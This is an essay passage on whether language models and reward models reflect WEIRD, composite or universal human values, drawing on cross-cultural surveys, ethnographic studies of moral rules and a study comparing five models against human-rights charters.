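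Suppose a neighbour asks a household robot where the family's daughter is, and the robot replies that she is at the cinema with her boyfriend. Many people would give the same reply, so it is possible human behaviour. How typical it is depends on how much people in that place tell their neighbours. But the daughter has kept the boyfriend secret, so the reply is not acceptable to her. It would embarrass her in some families and could put her in danger in others.

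A language model trained to predict human text can produce almost anything people have written, including cruelty, so matching something a person might do is a low standard. Questionnaires mostly test whether a model's answers are typical. Rewarding an agent's behaviour makes that behaviour more frequent, so rewards need to reflect what people find acceptable, and typical behaviour is an imperfect guide to that.

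### Like WEIRD people

Atari and colleagues argue that anyone who compares a model with "humans" should say which humans. People learn how to think and judge from those around them, so there is no culture-free human for a model to resemble. A bigger model would not necessarily be less skewed towards WEIRD people, because its extra text would probably come from them too, which the paper calls "WEIRD in, WEIRD out".

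The best evidence for this position is that a model's answers become steadily less similar to people's as cultural distance from the United States grows. Asking a model to answer as a "typical person" does not remove this bias. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that answers given under this instruction fell in the Catholic European part of the World Values Survey's map. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) also provides some evidence, from researchers who use simulated participants to plan behavioural experiments. They disagreed about how closely the simulations resembled the people they study, and judging by interviews, this may have depended on which population each of them worked with.

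The claim that "human-like" means like one part of humanity is weaker outside broad questions of value. Elle found that reward models matched Americans with less schooling relatively well, which is the opposite of what the E ("educated") in WEIRD would predict. On everyday norms, models captured more of what is distinctive about Asian societies than about Western ones.

### Like no actual group

A model can be closer to WEIRD people than to anyone else and still not be very close to them. Atari and colleagues reduced the survey answers to a few scales that capture the main differences between nations. GPT was near the WEIRD countries on the two most important scales, but on the next two it was an outlier compared with all the human populations.

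On this view, a model's judgements combine text from many groups with the choices of labellers and developers, and the result need not match any society. Atari and colleagues point out that training a model to avoid harmful output may make it less like people, who do say harmful things. The mix also varies between models, since reward models trained on the same data but built on different base models can differ in how much they favour words about personal goals or social bonds. When the default profile resembles the United States, the resemblance is to the model's own inaccurate picture of that country.

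People in any society also disagree with each other. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* found that a model's answers varied much less than people's. So a model whose average answer matched the average Italian's would still not resemble Italians as a group.

The composite may mix periods as well as places. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compared a survey of everyday norms with one from about 20 years earlier. The average rating for crying rose by 0.56 points on a scale five points wide, with increases in all 22 societies compared. The rating for flirting fell by 0.34 points. A model trained on several decades of text could reproduce a mixture of old and new manners that no longer suits anyone, although nobody appears to have tested this.

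The effect of language is the least certain part of the argument. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a study of one model, used a single official Arabic translation of its questions. The paper acknowledges that it cannot separate the effect of the language from the effect of that translation's wording.

The first two positions are compatible but suggest different remedies. If every model leaned the same way, developers could measure the lean once and correct for it, but if each model has its own mix of leanings, they have to test every new model in every language they plan to use.

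### Shared moral rules

If people everywhere approve of helping relatives, returning favours and leaving other people's belongings alone, it may matter little whose text a model learned from, because almost any large collection of text would teach these rules.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, looked for such rules in anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies. Their theory is that moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation, so people should approve of the same kinds of cooperative behaviour wherever those problems arise. They searched 3,460 paragraphs about ethics for signs that people considered any of seven behaviours good or bad. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed dominance. The table shows how many societies had at least one record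 of approval.

| Behaviour | Societies with a record of approval |
|---|---|
| Respecting others' property | 90% |
| Helping family | 78% |
| Helping one's group | 73% |
| Returning favours and avenging injuries | 72% |
| Respecting superiors | 58% |
| Being brave | 53% |
| Dividing disputed resources fairly | 15% |

The anthropologists were not looking for these seven behaviours, so a missing record does not mean disapproval. The researchers also defined fairness strictly, counting only divisions that settled or prevented a dispute and leaving out general praise for sharing. Even so, fair division has the least support, and it is the rule that matters most for a bargaining agent.

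Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, extended the search to 256 societies using software that counted words associated with each behaviour. They again found most of the behaviours in most societies, but this does not add much certainty because the software overcounted heavily. In a sample where human coders had found 138 paragraphs approving of help for family, it flagged 579, and 469 of those were wrong.

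It also found apparent exceptions. One ethnographer wrote that the !Kung San of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and do not admire brave, aggressive men. Another reported that the Pashtun encourage children to steal and see a successful theft as a sign of self-reliance. Alfano and colleagues interpret such cases as conflicts between moral values, such as courage outranking property. This explanation is plausible for theft, but if every exception can count as one value outranking another, it is hard to see what evidence could refute the theory. The psychologist Paul Bloom raised a similar worry in a published comment on the 60-society study.

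#### Objections from the critics

Bloom also objected that morality covers much more than cooperation, including sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that many sexual rules may turn out to be about cooperation, but agreed that this remains to be shown. *Gods are watching and so what?* warns of general weaknesses in the method, because databases of coded ethnographies have systematic gaps and do not sample cultures representatively. Curry and colleagues did choose their 60 societies to reduce the sampling problem.

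The philosopher David Wong notes that people in the Confucian tradition value ritual ways of greeting others partly for their grace, and not only because they express respect. A reward that checks only whether the greeting robot is respectful would leave out the grace of the greeting.

Curry and colleagues acknowledge their study's most important limitation, which is that they could not measure how strongly people held each value or what they did when values conflicted. Their impression was that some societies put family above the group and others did the reverse. Wong gives an example of such a disagreement within Confucianism. Confucius held that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi later held that a son should follow what is right rather than his father.

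An agent's reward has to prioritize one value over another in such conflicts, so two societies with the same values may still need different rewards. A model may also give a shared value too little weight. None of the 60 societies disapproved of respect for superiors, but the models that Ghate and colleagues tested preferred replies that did not call for more respect for authority.

#### Agreement about everyday behaviour

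Modern survey data also support the idea of shared rules. Eriksson and colleagues ranked their societies by how much people prioritised care and freedom over loyalty, authority and purity, then compared the more individualistic half with the rest. The two halves agreed closely about which behaviours seem vulgar, such as kissing in a job interview (a correlation of 0.96), and which seem inconsiderate, such as laughing out loud in a library (0.92).

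The societies differed in how much these concerns mattered. People in more individualistic societies were more permissive overall, especially about vulgar behaviour, but stricter about inconsiderate behaviour. A reward based on their standards could be too lenient about kissing and too strict about noise for people in less individualistic societies.

### WEIRD leanings worth keeping

Some of the values that set WEIRD countries apart protect people. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, report that 91% of New Zealanders say it is never justified for a man to beat his wife, compared with 23% of people in Tajikistan. GPT-3.5 also chose "never". A model that matched local opinion everywhere would sometimes give a worse answer.

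The researchers put questions from the World Values Survey to five older models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-3, the Chinese model Qwen, and BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages. For each country, they measured how similar each model's distribution of answers was to that of the people surveyed there. They also scored countries on the five parts of WEIRD, using sources such as average years of schooling and Freedom House's ratings of political rights. They then ranked the countries by similarity to each model and by these scores. The more closely the two rankings matched, the more WEIRD they considered the model. They measured the match with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

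GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM each checked every answer for conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and three regional human rights charters, article by article. An answer counted as a violation if at least two of the three models classified it as one.

| Model | Match to Western countries | Match to democratic countries | Violations: Universal Declaration | Southeast Asian charter | Arab charter | African charter |
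|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 13.9% | 16.7% | 13.0% | 15.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 11.9% | 13.5% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 16.4% | 16.2% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 0.30 | 14.0% | 13.7% | 15.4% | 15.6% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.30 | 15.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 15.2% |

All five models matched democratic countries better than undemocratic ones, which is further evidence that models are WEIRD-like. But the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to produce outputs that violate human rights, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off.

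The table gives this conclusion little support. The 2% to 4% difference is roughly that between these two models and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 was at least as WEIRD as GPT-4 on the two measures in the table. But under the Universal Declaration, Qwen's violation rate was only 0.1 points higher than GPT-3.5's, and BLOOM's was 1.7 points higher, which is about six answers, since the percentages imply roughly 350 answers per model. Under all three regional charters, BLOOM had fewer violations than GPT-3.5. GPT-4 may have done best because it was more capable or had more safety training, rather than because it was more WEIRD.

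The count of violations is also rough. The assessors' verdicts agreed with a human check 91% of the time, but if only about 14% of answers are violations, an assessor that never reported one would be right about 86% of the time. One flagged answer said that opposition candidates in "this country" are fairly often prevented from running for election, but someone who makes that factual claim may well disapprove of the practice. Other examples are clearer, such as agreeing that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is, but GPT-3.5, one of the most WEIRD models, gave that answer too.

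#### A pluralist reply

A critic can also question the standard itself. Curry and colleagues quote the executive board of the American Anthropological Association, which argued in 1947 that what one society considers a human right another may consider anti-social. Zhou and colleagues partly meet this objection by using regional charters, which share many principles with the Universal Declaration. But governments adopted those charters, and their citizens may not agree with every article.

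Wong defends a more moderate position, pluralism. He argues that there may be no single correct way to resolve every serious conflict between values, but that this does not make every resolution acceptable. A pluralist can accept a minimum set of rights and still object to most of a model's WEIRD leanings, because rights justify very few of them. For example, a ban on wife-beating does not require a robot to prefer handshakes or first names, or to treat religion as unimportant.

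These rights also have support outside WEIRD countries. In Tajikistan, 23% of people said that wife-beating is never justified, and Zhou and colleagues cite Costa Rica as a non-WEIRD country with strong protections. Developers who want to keep such protections could write them down as explicit principles. Zhou and colleagues suggest a version of this, Constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles, but they expect it to solve only part of the problem.

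### Whether human priors make agents safer

People hope that rewards from language models will lead agents to avoid causing harm without anyone having to list every possible kind, and some evidence supports this. The game agents described earlier often chose less violent actions when guided by models of social norms. People in different societies also agree more about serious harm than about manners. ProSocial World's *Are large scale societies outliers* describes a cross-cultural study in which people judged harms less severely if they happened far away or long ago, or if a local leader had approved them, but still considered them unacceptable.

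Shared disapproval also remains when a model compresses the differences between societies. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that people in one society rate an assault −2.0 and the average across societies is −2.4. A model that keeps half of the difference estimates −2.2 for that society, which is still a strong penalty. Mild disapproval is more easily lost, as in the earlier example of the unwelcome handshake. Such errors are most likely where norms are mild and societies disagree, as with much of everyday manners.

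Even for serious harm, an agent could learn people's exceptions along with their rules. If it learned that harm matters less when the victim is far away or when someone in authority approves, it might be less careful with strangers online or too willing to follow a harmful order. A WEIRD prior would not solve this, since urban Americans made such exceptions at least as much as people in several of the small-scale societies.

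In other areas, a widely shared rule still leaves the agent with a lot to get wrong:

- **Fair division:** People can disagree even within one society. In a comment on the 60-society study, Smith and Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. That player considered a split in proportion to work fairer, while the other considered an equal split fairer.
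- **Hospitality:** One ethnographer reported that the Navajo expect people to repay every favour. Another reported that they give help freely and that one man expressed his thanks by saying, "you can do it again some day". A robot that immediately offered something in return would follow one description and contradict the other.
- **Hierarchy:** Everyone involved may agree that elders deserve respect but disagree about whether a first-name welcome shows it.
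- **Privacy:** Curry and colleagues counted respect for people's homes and personal space as part of respect for property. But they noticed that societies varied considerably in who could own what, and a robot has to know whose permission it needs before it opens a door or answers a neighbour's question.

A human prior is therefore more useful for preventing an assault than for deciding what to tell a neighbour. It may also make the remaining errors harder to notice, because designers have little reason to check the manners of an agent in a particular town if it behaves sensibly in most situations.

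### Which position the evidence favours

No single position fits all the evidence, partly because the studies test different meanings of "human-like".

| Evidence | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| Models' answers on broad values | WEIRD-like, with some features that match no population |
| Models' estimates of everyday norms | Like no actual group |
| Reward models' secular and self-expression lean | WEIRD-like in part, since some non-Western societies are also secular |
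| Differences between reward models with different base models | Like no actual group |
| Score differences between languages and dialects | Like no actual group, because the direction varies, except for the preference for answers in mainstream American English |
| Ethnographies and surveys of everyday norms | Shared rules, but not shared priorities |
| Bargaining in small-scale societies | Against a single human standard for fair offers |
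| Comparison of models with human-rights charters | Weak support for keeping some WEIRD leanings |

Researchers could settle some of these disagreements by testing more models against more societies, or by finding out how people rank shared values when those values conflict. But the dispute over which leanings to keep is partly about values. A survey can show that 23% of people in Tajikistan reject wife-beating outright, but it can't show whether a robot there should side with them against the majority.

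The same is true of the robot that told the neighbour about the boyfriend. Researchers could ask parents, neighbours and daughters in every country whether its answer was acceptable, and the groups would probably disagree. Someone would still have to decide how much the daughter's objection should count if most others approved.
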